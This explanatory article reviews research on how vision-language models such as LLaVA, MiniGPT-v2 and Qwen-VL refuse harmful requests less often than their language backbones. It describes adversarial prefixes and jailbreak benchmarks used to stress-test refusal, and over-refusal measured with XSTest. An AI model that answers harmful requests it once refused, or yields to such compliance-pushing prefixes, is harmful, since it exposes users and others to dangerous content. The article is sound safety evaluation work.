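# How much refusal vision-language models lose compared with the language models they are built from

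## What is a language backbone, and what does it mean for a vision-language model to lose refusal?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can, for example, ask it about a chart or a photograph of a broken pipe. Developers built most open VLMs by adding an image-processing component to a language model that handled only text. The VLM's language backbone is that text-only model, with the weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) it had before it was converted into a VLM.

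Backbones often come with safety tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malware. A backbone may lose some or all of this refusal when it is converted into a VLM, and early open VLMs refused less often than their backbones did. Measuring the loss takes some care because a VLM in normal use has different weights from its backbone and also receives an image as part of its input.

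### How a picture reaches the language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant. LLaVA is the usual example of an adapter-built VLM, which connects an image encoder to an existing language model through a small trained module. It processes a question about a picture in three steps.

The image encoder first converts the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing one patch of the picture. LLaVA takes its encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match pictures with captions. Next comes the projector. The language model represents every word or word fragment (a token) as a vector of fixed length, and the encoder's vectors do not fit into that space. In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix W, which converts them by multiplication:

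H = W · Z

Here Z stands for the encoder's vectors and H for the projected vectors, which have the same length as token vectors. The language model then receives the projected image vectors and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates the answer one token at a time. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes this process for a later LLaVA version. The same layers of the language model process both the image vectors and the token vectors.

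The survey *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists two common connectors besides projection. Learnable queries are a small set of trained vectors that extract a summary of the picture. Cross-attention uses extra layers to feed image features into the language model.

LLaVA was trained in two stages. In stage one, the developers trained only W, on 595,000 pictures with captions, and kept the image encoder and the language model frozen. This trained W to produce vectors from which the unchanged language model could generate the right caption. In stage two, called visual instruction tuning, they trained both W and the language model and kept the encoder frozen. They used 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning problems about pictures, which GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates without access to the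 pictures.

Stage one leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so on a question without an image it behaves as the backbone does. If the finished VLM refuses less on plain text, stage two must be the cause. Developers can't easily avoid training the language model in that stage. *Vision-Flan* (2024) reports that tuning only the projector during visual instruction tuning made performance significantly worse, while tuning only the language model worked about as well as tuning both. Some projects train small added matrices instead of the full weights, a technique known as LoRA, but these matrices also change how the model responds to text.

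Many of the safety studies use the successor, LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network and uses 558,000 samples in stage one and 665,000 in stage two. About 40,000 of the stage-two samples are text-only conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT transcripts that users shared. Training takes about a day on eight A100 processors, which helps explain why so many groups have built on the model. Researchers still used the recipe as a baseline in January 2026, for example in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

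### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to decline requests, so developers add one through further training. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) mentions several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on harmful prompts paired with examples of good responses. In training on human preferences, people compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In context distillation, the model trains on the outputs of another model instructed to behave safely.

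Backbones differ in how much of this training they received. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna v1.5, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna presumably learned much of its refusing by imitating ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues note in the LLaVA-1.5 paper that Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant from the same family, also went through RLHF. In both models, the same weights produce refusals and every other answer, so there is no separate safety component that stage two could leave untouched.

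### Three measurements on the same questions

Suppose that a researcher has a fixed set of harmful questions and counts refusals under three conditions. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Measurement | Model | Input | Refusals in 100 questions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language backbone, original weights | Text | 97 |
| B | VLM | The same text, no image | 90 |
| C | VLM | The same text plus an uninformative image | 40 |

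An uninformative image is a blank, noisy or unrelated picture that adds nothing to what the text asks. The difference between A and C then splits into two parts:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The left side is the total gap. A − B is the tuning gap, the refusal that the VLM has lost on plain text, where only the model differs. B − C is the attachment gap, the refusal lost when an image is added and the model stays the same. With the invented numbers, the total gap is 57 points, of which 7 are the tuning gap and 50 are the attachment gap. A study that measured only A and B would find the backbone's refusal nearly intact. If researchers measured only A and C, they would find more than half of it gone and might well attribute the whole loss to lost safety training.

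Either part of the total gap can be negative. If the VLM had refused 95 questions with the image attached, the attachment gap would be −5 and the total gap only 2.

The terms in the equation mean what their names suggest only if nothing else varies. To meet this condition for the tuning gap, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave the backbone and the VLM identical text with no image and set the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) to zero. For the attachment gap, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, kept the text identical to the byte and attached the same image file to every question in a condition, so that the image could not carry information about any particular question. They also collected both sides of each comparison in a single job, because the commercial models they tested gave varying answers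 even at temperature zero.

The decomposition has two limits. First, the original backbone cannot take images, so a fourth measurement, the backbone with an image, is impossible. The attachment gap therefore describes the VLM after visual training, which may have changed how the model reacts to images as well as to words. "Tuning" and "attachment" refer to the comparison in which a loss appears, not to its cause. Second, natively multimodal models, which their developers describe as trained on images and text together, have no separately released backbone. Without a backbone, A cannot be measured, and only the attachment gap can.

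### What counts as a refusal

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer. Many papers instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that count as answered. Some papers count every response that is not a refusal, while others count only responses that a judge finds harmful. Only the first definition converts directly into a refusal rate. In the invented example, C does not refuse 60 of the 100 questions. If 45 of those answers contain something harmful, the ASR is 60% by the first definition and 45% by the second.

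The remaining 15 answers would be neither refusals nor harmful, and such answers do occur in practice. Pantazopoulos and colleagues describe a model that, when asked how to screen job candidates by race, responds with measures against discrimination. They label such answers "neutral". Their other labels are "refusal", "harmful" and one for incoherent or repetitive output.

A model could reach a 100% refusal rate by declining everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, a benchmark that Zong and colleagues use, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that resemble them. For example, a model should decline to explain how to shoot a person but be willing to explain how to shoot a photo. If a model refuses fewer harmful questions, its results on the safe ones help show whether it has become worse at telling the two apart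 or is just more willing to answer anything.

The next step is to decide which answers are refusals. The method that needs the least computation is keyword matching. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and does not begin with an error or blocking message from the provider. This takes almost no computation, even for some 215,000 answers, and it catches standard refusals well. But if an answer apologises and then complies, keyword matching counts it as a refusal, and it can count a refusal in unusual words as compliance. Zong and colleagues also match phrases, and they ran a second check with Llama-Guard, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe.

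Classifier judges of that sort, and general language models working from a written rubric, assess the whole answer, but they have their own biases. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio as input, human annotators and a language-model judge labelled the same 500 answers. The humans labelled 186 unsafe and the judge 226. The judge flagged 43 answers that the humans considered safe, apparently because of their topic, and missed only 3 that the humans considered unsafe.

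A model asked how to open a neighbour's lock might apologise, point out that burglary is illegal and then add that locksmiths use a pick and a tension wrench. A keyword judge would count this answer as a refusal. A classifier might call it harmful because of the last clause, or harmless because that clause gives too little detail to help anyone. Human annotators could disagree too. When Pantazopoulos and colleagues labelled a shared subset of 100 answers, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That level of agreement is respectable, but well below what would make human labels an undisputed standard.

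These disagreements make absolute rates hard to compare between papers. Zhang and colleagues found that the ASR for the same stored answers varied by a factor of two to four depending on the judge, mainly because judges disagreed about whether half-finished code counted as a successful attack. Differences within one study hold up better, because the judge's strictness affects both of the rates being compared. When the same team re-scored answers to harmless but sensitive questions with a judge from another developer, the refusal rate was 2 to 12 points higher in every condition. But the change in refusal rate from adding a blank image stayed within five points of the original estimate for all three models they checked.

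This protection fails if an image changes the style of the answers, for example by adding hedging, and the judge misreads that style. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with 100 human labels from a related experiment in which the images carried content. Their judge overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for text-only questions and by 7.8 points for questions with images. That difference of nearly four points would bias an attachment gap by the same amount, and with only about 50 answers on each side, its confidence interval runs from −8.3 to +15.9. An error of that size would matter little to an attachment gap of 50 points, but it makes a gap of five or ten points from a single judge much less reliable.

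### Two uses of the word "backbone"

Papers also use the word "backbone" for different models. Pantazopoulos and colleagues use it for the original language model (measurement A). To simulate text-only input to their VLMs, they attach a blank white image (measurement C). They attribute the loss of refusal to visual instruction tuning, but without measuring B, their comparison gives only the total gap and cannot show how much of it comes from tuning.

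*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) uses "backbone" in a different sense, and evaluates the "LLM backbone" by giving the VLM a question without an image. The 1.91% of unsafe answers it reports for the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one dataset is therefore a result for LLaVA's tuned weights (B), not for the original Vicuna. The judge also treats "safe" as equivalent to "refused", so neutral answers count as refusals. This comparison measures the attachment gap and leaves out any refusal already lost during stage two. The paper also claims that correcting the model's internal activations can restore a VLM to the safety level of its backbone, which again means B. In the invented example, complete success would bring refusals back to 90 out of 100, without recovering the 7 lost to tuning.

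## How much less did early assistants refuse than their backbones?

Two comparisons from 2024 shaped this field. In February, Zong and colleagues released a text-only comparison of three VLMs with their backbones. In May, Pantazopoulos and colleagues presented a comparison using images at a workshop in Turin. Both concluded that the VLMs were less safe than their backbones. The VLMs they tested came out between August 2023 and January 2024, so the results are not a guide to current assistants. Researchers still use them as a starting point. For example, Zhang and colleagues cited the February paper in their 2026 work on how attaching an image affects refusal.

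On text-only prompts, the VLMs refused somewhat less often than their backbones. In every comparison on plain harmful requests, the VLM's refusal rate was at least four fifths of its backbone's.

### The same text, with no image

Zong and colleagues tested three adapter-built VLMs. Two were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, built on Vicuna v1.5 models of the same sizes. The third was MiniGPT-v2, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. LLaVA's developers updated all the language-model weights, while MiniGPT-v2's developers trained the language model through LoRA. The differences between backbone and VLM in this test are tuning gaps.

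The harmful requests came from two benchmarks. AdvBench consists of about 500 blunt instructions to do or write something harmful, on topics such as cybercrime and discrimination. XSTest has unsafe questions and harmless ones that resemble them. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered, with answers identified by keyword matching.

| Backbone → VLM | AdvBench | XSTest, unsafe questions | XSTest, safe questions |
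|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B → LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 3.28% → 6.45% | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B → LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.38% → 2.12% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.00% → 19.04% | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

The VLM answered more harmful requests than its backbone in all six comparisons, but the tuning gap ranges from 1.74 points to 19.04. How serious the smaller gaps look depends on how one expresses them. LLaVA-13B answered more than five times as many AdvBench requests as Vicuna-13B, which sounds like a collapse. In refusal rates, the same change is a fall from 99.6% to 97.9%. In counts, it is about 2 answers against 11. (The paper gives AdvBench's size as 500, but most of its percentages only work out to whole answers with 520 requests, the number assumed here.)

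Both the ratio and the absolute change are valid. Someone who runs a public service with millions of users would care about the ratio, because it predicts how many times as many harmful answers the service will give. The absolute change is a better guide to how much refusal survives, and for this pair nearly all of it did. The ratio is undefined for MiniGPT-v2 on AdvBench, because Llama-2-Chat refused every request and MiniGPT-v2 answered about 99.

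Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. Each model answered each question once at temperature zero, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of questions. For the 13B pair on XSTest, the count rose from 11 to 20 out of 200 answers, and a simple 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to +10 points. The XSTest intervals for the other two pairs exclude zero, at roughly 10 to 24 points for LLaVA-7B and 8 to 19 for MiniGPT-v2.

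Three pairs are too few to show that Llama-2-Chat's refusal, which came partly from RLHF, is more easily lost than Vicuna's. MiniGPT-v2 differs from LLaVA in its training data and its use of LoRA as well as its backbone. LLaVA itself lost more refusal when Zong and colleagues trained it with LoRA than with full training.

### Lost safety or a general shift towards answering?

All three VLMs also answered more of the harmless questions that only look alarming than their backbones did, as the last column of the table shows. Vicuna-7B wrongly refused 65 of the 250 safe questions, while LLaVA-7B refused only 22. Visual instruction tuning therefore led to 34 fewer refusals of unsafe questions and 43 fewer refusals of safe ones for this pair. Zong and colleagues describe the result as forgotten safety alignment, but they also observe that the tuned models had become more likely to accept instructions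 of any kind.

A model that refuses less might have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might tell them apart as well as before but have a higher threshold for refusing. XSTest can help separate these possibilities because it includes both harmful and harmless questions.

Comparing raw percentages is awkward here, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists developed for yes-or-no judgements, deals with this by converting each rate to a z-score, its position on a bell curve. A refusal rate of 50% becomes 0, one of 84% becomes about 1 and one of 97.7% about 2. The measure of how well a model separates unsafe from safe questions is then

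d′ = z(refusal rate on unsafe questions) − z(refusal rate on safe questions)

d′ falls if a model loses the ability to recognise harm, but it doesn't change if the model only becomes more willing to answer, because both z-scores then fall by the same amount.

Calculated from the rates in the table, d′ goes from 1.95 to 1.98 for the 7B LLaVA pair, from 2.28 to 2.33 for the 13B pair and from 2.36 to 2.19 for MiniGPT-v2. With so few questions, chance could explain all three changes. On XSTest, the VLMs distinguished harmful from harmless questions about as well as their backbones did, and the whole loss of refusal looks like a general shift towards answering.

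This weakens the idea that visual training erased what the backbone had learned about harm. The loss can still do harm, whatever its cause, because a user who asks LLaVA-7B an unsafe question is more likely to get an answer than one who asks its backbone.

MiniGPT-v2's AdvBench result fits this account badly. On XSTest's unsafe questions, its z-score fell by about 0.9. Its backbone refused every AdvBench request, so a drop of that size should have led MiniGPT-v2 to answer only a few per cent of them, but it answered 19%. AdvBench has no harmless counterpart, so d′ can't be calculated for it. MiniGPT-v2 may have answered more than expected because AdvBench's requests are commands, which instruction tuning trains a model to obey, whereas XSTest's prompts are questions. The paper does not test this.

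Refusal was one of several text abilities that changed during visual training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, LLaVA-7B scored 36.5, compared with 48.6 for Vicuna-7B, and the 13B model scored about ten points below its backbone. But on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the quality of open-ended answers, all three VLMs stayed within two points of their backbones. They still worked as assistants, so a general breakdown does not explain the change in refusal.

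### Why a small gap can become a large one

Zong and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test with a fixed sentence added to each request to push the model towards compliance. Vicuna-13B then answered 49.8% of requests and LLaVA-13B answered 74.2%, so the gap between them grew from under 2 points to more than 24. The gap for the 7B pair grew from 3 points to 9 (69.4% for Vicuna and 78.3% for LLaVA), while the gap between MiniGPT-v2 and its backbone shrank from 19 points to 15 (7.5% for the backbone and 22.5% for MiniGPT-v2).

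Measured in z-scores, LLaVA-13B's refusal is lower than Vicuna-13B's by about the same amount on plain requests (0.64) as with the added sentence (0.65). For the 7B pair, the gaps are 0.32 and 0.27. This suggests that the added sentence did not expose a much deeper weakness in LLaVA-13B, even though the two models' results differ more with it. Vicuna-13B refuses nearly every plain AdvBench request by a wide margin, so LLaVA-13B can become a good deal more willing to answer before many results change. The added sentence brings Vicuna-13B close to even odds of refusing, where a shift of the same size changes a quarter of the results.

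The match may be this close by luck, since the plain figures for the 13B pair rest on 2 and 11 answers. Either way, AdvBench's plain requests are so obviously harmful that a well-trained backbone refuses nearly 100% of them, and almost any tuning gap will look small on a benchmark with refusal rates that high.

### How a second judge changes the result

All the figures so far depend on matching refusal phrases. Zong and colleagues report the scores from their second check, with Llama-Guard, in an appendix. The next table shows the gap between VLM and backbone in percentage points, using keyword scoring and Llama-Guard.

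| Pair | AdvBench | AdvBench with added sentence | XSTest, unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 3.2 / 4.4 | 8.9 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 9.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 1.7 / 0.2 | 24.4 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 0.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 / 10.4 | 15.0 / 11.4 | 13.5 / 4.5 |

Llama-Guard gives a smaller gap than keyword matching in eight of the nine cells. For the 13B pair on plain text, the gap nearly disappears. Llama-Guard flagged one AdvBench answer from Vicuna and two from LLaVA, and two XSTest answers from each. The paper says these scores are generally in line with keyword matching. That is true of the direction of most results, but not their size.

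The paper prefers keyword matching because Llama-Guard misses some harmful answers. In its example, LLaVA-13B wrote a fake product review when asked for one that would manipulate sales. Llama-Guard classified the review as safe, presumably because it reads like one from an enthusiastic customer. Keyword matching correctly counted the response as a non-refusal.

One such case doesn't settle which judge to trust, and the two measure different things. By the keyword count, LLaVA-7B failed to refuse 53 of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions, while Llama-Guard flagged 22 of its answers as harmful. So at least 31 answers were neither recognised as refusals nor flagged as harmful. Some may be harmful answers that Llama-Guard missed, like the fake review. Others may be refusals worded in ways the keyword list doesn't cover, or answers that interpreted a harmful question as harmless. If visual training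 changed how a model phrases its refusals, keyword matching would count the new phrasing as lost refusal and make the gap look larger than it is.

Keyword matching can also overcount refusals. It counted every Llama-2-Chat answer to AdvBench as a refusal, yet Llama-Guard flagged about 11 of those answers as unsafe. Either those answers contained an apology followed by harmful material, or Llama-Guard flagged them for their topic alone.

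The tuning gaps of LLaVA-7B and MiniGPT-v2 on plain requests remain after the change of judge, although most shrink by around half. For LLaVA-13B, the evidence on plain requests is too weak to show that it produced more harmful content than Vicuna. The two differ clearly under both judges only in the adversarial condition.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, also make the comparison less certain. Zong and colleagues used each model's default prompt if it had one. Otherwise they used a general prompt that describes a curious user and a helpful, detailed and polite assistant but doesn't mention harmful requests. A backbone and its VLM could therefore run under different prompts. If Llama-2-Chat's prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful content and MiniGPT-v2's did not, some of the 19-point gap on AdvBench would come from the prompt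 rather than the weights. A stricter design would run both models under both prompts.

### Three more pairs, with a picture attached

Pantazopoulos and colleagues used fewer questions but had people read the answers. They took 40 questions from an existing collection, five for each of eight prohibited scenarios, such as fraud and violations of privacy. They asked each question once on its own and once after each of four adversarial prefixes, which made 200 prompts. The three backbones answered each prompt once, and the VLMs answered each twice, with a different kind of image each time, for a total of 1,800 responses.

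One of the two images was plain white, and the other was the picture from LLaVA's training data that CLIP rated the closest match to the question. Only the white image gives the total gap as defined earlier, because the retrieved picture is related to the request and is therefore not uninformative.

The researchers labelled every response themselves, with the moderate agreement noted above, and discarded 38 that fitted none of the main labels. Human labelling avoids the worst errors of phrase matching, but the researchers began with the hypothesis that VLMs would be less safe, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which model wrote each answer.

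The VLM gave more harmful responses than its language model in all three pairs:

| VLM | Language model it was compared with | Difference in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 13B | 6 points more on plain questions, 27.5 more with adversarial prefixes |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-Chat 7B | More harmful responses, but at lower levels than in the LLaVA pair; values only in a chart |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2-Chat 7B | The same pattern as for Qwen-VL-Chat; values only in a chart |

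LLaVA's six-point difference on the plain questions amounts to two or three questions out of 40. Unless harmful answers were very rare in both models, the margin of error is more than ten points either way, so the result is compatible with no loss. The adversarial result is much firmer. The 160 prompts are not independent, since they repeat the same 40 questions, but a difference of 27.5 points would be hard to attribute to chance even with 40 observations for each model.

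With plain questions, the VLMs gave more harmful responses when the image was related to the question than when it was blank, but the reverse was true with adversarial prefixes. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model generates a response to fit the instruction, the image and its safety training at once, and that an adversarial prefix is a stronger signal than anything in the image. They did not test this hypothesis.

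### Did the VLMs come from the models they were compared with?

Two of these three pairs do not compare the vision-language model with its actual backbone. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) report in *Qwen-VL* that they started from the pre-trained weights of Qwen-7B rather than from the chat model. They trained it on images and text, unfroze the whole language model in the second stage, and finally turned it into Qwen-VL-Chat with 350,000 instruction examples. Qwen-Chat is a separate assistant made from the same starting point. Qwen-VL-Chat never received any safety tuning that Qwen-Chat may have had, so it could not have lost it. The difference between the two shows that one assistant is safer than the other, but not that visual training removed anything.

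The InternLM pair is a closer match. In *InternLM-XComposer2*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identify their language model as InternLM2-7B-Chat-SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, while Pantazopoulos and colleagues list InternLM2-Chat 7B. If the listed model had been further trained on human preferences, part of its safety advantage would come from a step that the VLM's real backbone had missed.

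InternLM-XComposer2 is an interesting case for another reason, because Dong and colleagues designed it to preserve the language model's abilities. They added LoRA matrices that act only on image tokens. For a text token x, a layer computes W₀x + B₀, exactly as in the backbone. For an image token, the layer adds a second term:

W₀x + W_B W_A x + B₀

Here W₀ and B₀ are the layer's original weights and bias, and W_A and W_B are the two added matrices. As long as W₀ stays frozen, the model's answers to plain text cannot change. But Dong and colleagues froze it only in the first phase. In the second phase, they trained everything together. They set the language model's learning rate to a fifth of the normal rate and took 10% of the data from InternLM2's own text training set.

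Pantazopoulos and colleagues assume that this phase included no safety training, but InternLM2's text data could well contain examples of refusals. If it does, InternLM-XComposer2 is not a clean case of benign fine-tuning, and its result shows how much refusal remained after fine-tuning that included some refusals. Bai and colleagues also mixed text-only dialogue into the last stage of Qwen-VL-Chat's training, but they do not say whether it included safety examples.

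LLaVA and Vicuna are the only exact match among the three pairs, and the only pair that appears in both studies, at the 13-billion-parameter size. The results roughly agree, with a gap of a few points on plain requests (1.7 and 4.5 in the keyword scores, 6 in the human labels) and about 25 points under adversarial pressure.

Zong and colleagues measured the tuning gap, and Pantazopoulos and colleagues measured the total gap. Subtracting the first from the second does not give the attachment gap, because the studies used different questions, and one counted every non-refusal while the other counted only harmful answers. Separating the two parts for this pair would take one more run of LLaVA on the same 40 questions with no image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues say they did not try removing the image completely.

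## Why does training on harmless image data weaken refusal?

LLaVA's developers built it by training Vicuna on questions about pictures and some ordinary conversations. The resulting model refused less than Vicuna, even on plain text. Visual instruction tuning therefore looks like a case of benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains no harmful content and is not meant to change safety behaviour.

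Researchers have offered three explanations for the loss. The training data may contain some harmful examples. The new training may have made the model forget what it learned in safety tuning. Or the model may have learned to comply by default from hundreds of thousands of examples in which nearly every request gets an answer.

### Is image data worse than text?

Refusal also weakens after benign fine-tuning on text alone. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on three ordinary datasets. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000, written by employees of the software company Databricks. The third has images and consists of 80,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, which GPT-4 wrote for the original LLaVA. For that run, they connected the language model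 to a CLIP image encoder, as LLaVA's developers had done. Each run went through its data once, with the same learning rate and batch size (the number of examples behind each update of the weights).

They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, meaning the model did what the instruction asked without reservation. This is stricter than an ASR that counts every non-refusal.

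| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Training on LLaVA-Instruct led to the most harmful answers, 62 against 53 for Alpaca. A simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +8.5 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The difference from Dolly is larger, at 22 answers, but Dolly is also the smallest dataset. With equal batch sizes, training updated the model's weights about 114 times on Dolly, 390 times on Alpaca and 625 times on LLaVA-Instruct. The number of updates can't fully explain the results, though, because the rate of harmful answers on Alpaca was 16.7% after three passes through the data and 13.0% after five.

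The LLaVA-Instruct figure also measures something slightly different from the other two. Qi and colleagues attached an image of random noise to every harmful instruction they gave the LLaVA-Instruct model, so the image may account for part of the 18.8-point gap. They also removed safety-related examples from Alpaca (1,902) and Dolly (387) to simulate a developer who takes no safety precautions, but they don't mention doing this for LLaVA-Instruct.

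Training settings affected the harmfulness rate more than the choice between images and text did. With Alpaca, a harmless text dataset, cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the rate from 16.1% to 23.6%, and also multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 raised it to 46.4%. By comparison, the three datasets differed by less than seven points.

Other groups have repeated the text result, so the effect does not require images. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists experiments in which a Llama-2 chat model became less safe after training on school maths problems, as did Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models after training on Alpaca.

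Full VLM training may still weaken refusal more than a short training run on text. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, it answered 5.2% of AdvBench requests, as scored by keyword matching. MiniGPT-v2, which is also built on Llama-2-7B-Chat, answered 19% by the same measure in the comparison of released models described earlier. The two models differ in training method, amount of data and possibly system prompt, so this does not show that images caused the difference.

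### Was LLaVA's training data really harmless?

Zong and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning data through Llama-Guard, which flagged 247 examples as unsafe. The harmful material they found in VLM training data included explicit sexual content, insults aimed at religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and prompts users had written to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Llama-Guard misses some harmful content, so the true number is probably higher.

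About one in 2,700 examples was flagged, but a model can learn a lot from a few harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on just ten harmful requests with harmful answers, its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 50%. With 100 examples, it rose to 80%. The training data in that experiment contained only harmful examples, each used five times. LLaVA's flagged examples were scattered among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones, so their effect is hard to predict without a test.

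Zong and colleagues ran that test by deleting the flagged examples and retraining LLaVA-1.5 at both sizes, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The table shows the share of text-only harmful requests that each model answered before and after the deletion.

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with added sentence | XSTest, unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.28% | 69.42% | 9.5% |
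| LLaVA-7B, full fine-tuning | 6.45% → 5.77% | 78.27% → 73.27% | 26.5% → 22.5% |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA | 10.62% → 5.96% | 82.31% → 75.96% | 31.0% → 21.5% |
| Vicuna-13B (backbone) | 0.38% | 49.81% | 5.5% |
| LLaVA-13B, full fine-tuning | 2.12% → 1.73% | 74.23% → 63.46% | 10.0% → 6.5% |
| LLaVA-13B, LoRA | 4.42% → 0.96% | 82.69% → 63.27% | 14.5% → 10.5% |

Cleaning the data lowered the ASR in all twelve comparisons, but never to the backbone's level. It closed between about a fifth and more than four fifths of the tuning gap. For the 7B model with full fine-tuning, it closed about a fifth of the gap on plain AdvBench requests (about four answers out of 520) and a quarter on XSTest (about eight out of 200). Each condition had only one training run, so any one of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a drop in all twelve comparisons.

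Some of the remaining gaps are also very small. The cleaned 13B model with full fine-tuning answered 13 of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions, while Vicuna-13B answered 11. Two larger gaps are the clearest evidence that cleaning was not enough. The cleaned 7B model's answer rate on the unsafe XSTest questions was still 13 percentage points higher than its backbone's, and the cleaned 13B model's rate on AdvBench was nearly 14 points higher than its backbone's when the requests included the sentence that pushes towards compliance.

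All four cleaned models also still answered more of XSTest's safe questions than their backbones did, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Much of the general shift towards answering therefore remained after the harmful examples were removed.

With the original data, models trained with LoRA lost more of the backbone's refusal than fully fine-tuned models in every comparison on harmful requests, even though LoRA changes far fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small sets of examples, including harmful ones. The retrained models support this, because the two methods gave similar results once the data had been cleaned (5.77% and 5.96% on AdvBench for the 7B model).

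Qi and colleagues also found a higher harmfulness rate after LoRA than after full fine-tuning on Alpaca, 25.2% compared with 16.1%. But their LoRA run used batches of 16, and full fine-tuning with that batch size gave 23.6%, so batch size could explain most of the difference. It is less likely to explain Zong and colleagues' result, because deleting 247 examples brought the two methods' results together, which would not have happened if different settings had caused the difference.

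### Refusal after training on filtered data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both the text and the pictures before training. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with Llama-2-Chat 7B as the backbone. They checked every question and answer with Llama-Guard 3, a later version of the classifier Zong and colleagues used, and checked the pictures for sexual content with a separate detector. They dropped any example whose text or picture failed.

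They measured safety on two text-only benchmarks, SorryBench and WildJailbreak, and used Llama-Guard 3, which had also filtered the training data, to judge whether answers were harmful. Using the same classifier for both helps because any type of harmful content it cannot recognise might have passed the filter, but would not have counted towards the ASR either. The measured rise therefore consists of answers the classifier flagged, even though they had removed everything it flagged from the training data.

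| Measure | Llama-2-Chat 7B | After visual training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| ASR, average of the two | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Refusal of safe XSTest questions | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Average of seven knowledge and reasoning tests | 51.4 | 51.4 |

The average ASR rose by 44 points, much more than the tuning gaps in the previous section. But WildJailbreak accounts for almost nine tenths of the weight in that average, and many of its requests are worded to get past refusals. On SorryBench, where most requests are direct, the rise was just under 20 points. MiniGPT-v2's gap on AdvBench and the rise Qi and colleagues measured after training on LLaVA-Instruct were both 19 points. All three models started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the tests and judges are so different that the close agreement doesn't mean much.

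Adversarial wording may have exposed a larger loss of refusal than plain requests did. Measured in z-scores, refusal changed by about 0.9 on SorryBench's plain requests and 1.4 on WildJailbreak's adversarial ones. A uniform increase in willingness to answer would have produced similar changes on both benchmarks, as it did for LLaVA-13B with and without the added sentence.

Lee and colleagues also tested versions of the model saved every 400 updates, and the ASR on text rose as training went on. This is evidence that the loss did not come from one faulty batch of data or some late step. It does not show which of the three explanations is right, because harmful examples scattered at random through the data, gradual forgetting and a growing tendency to comply would all make the ASR rise during training.

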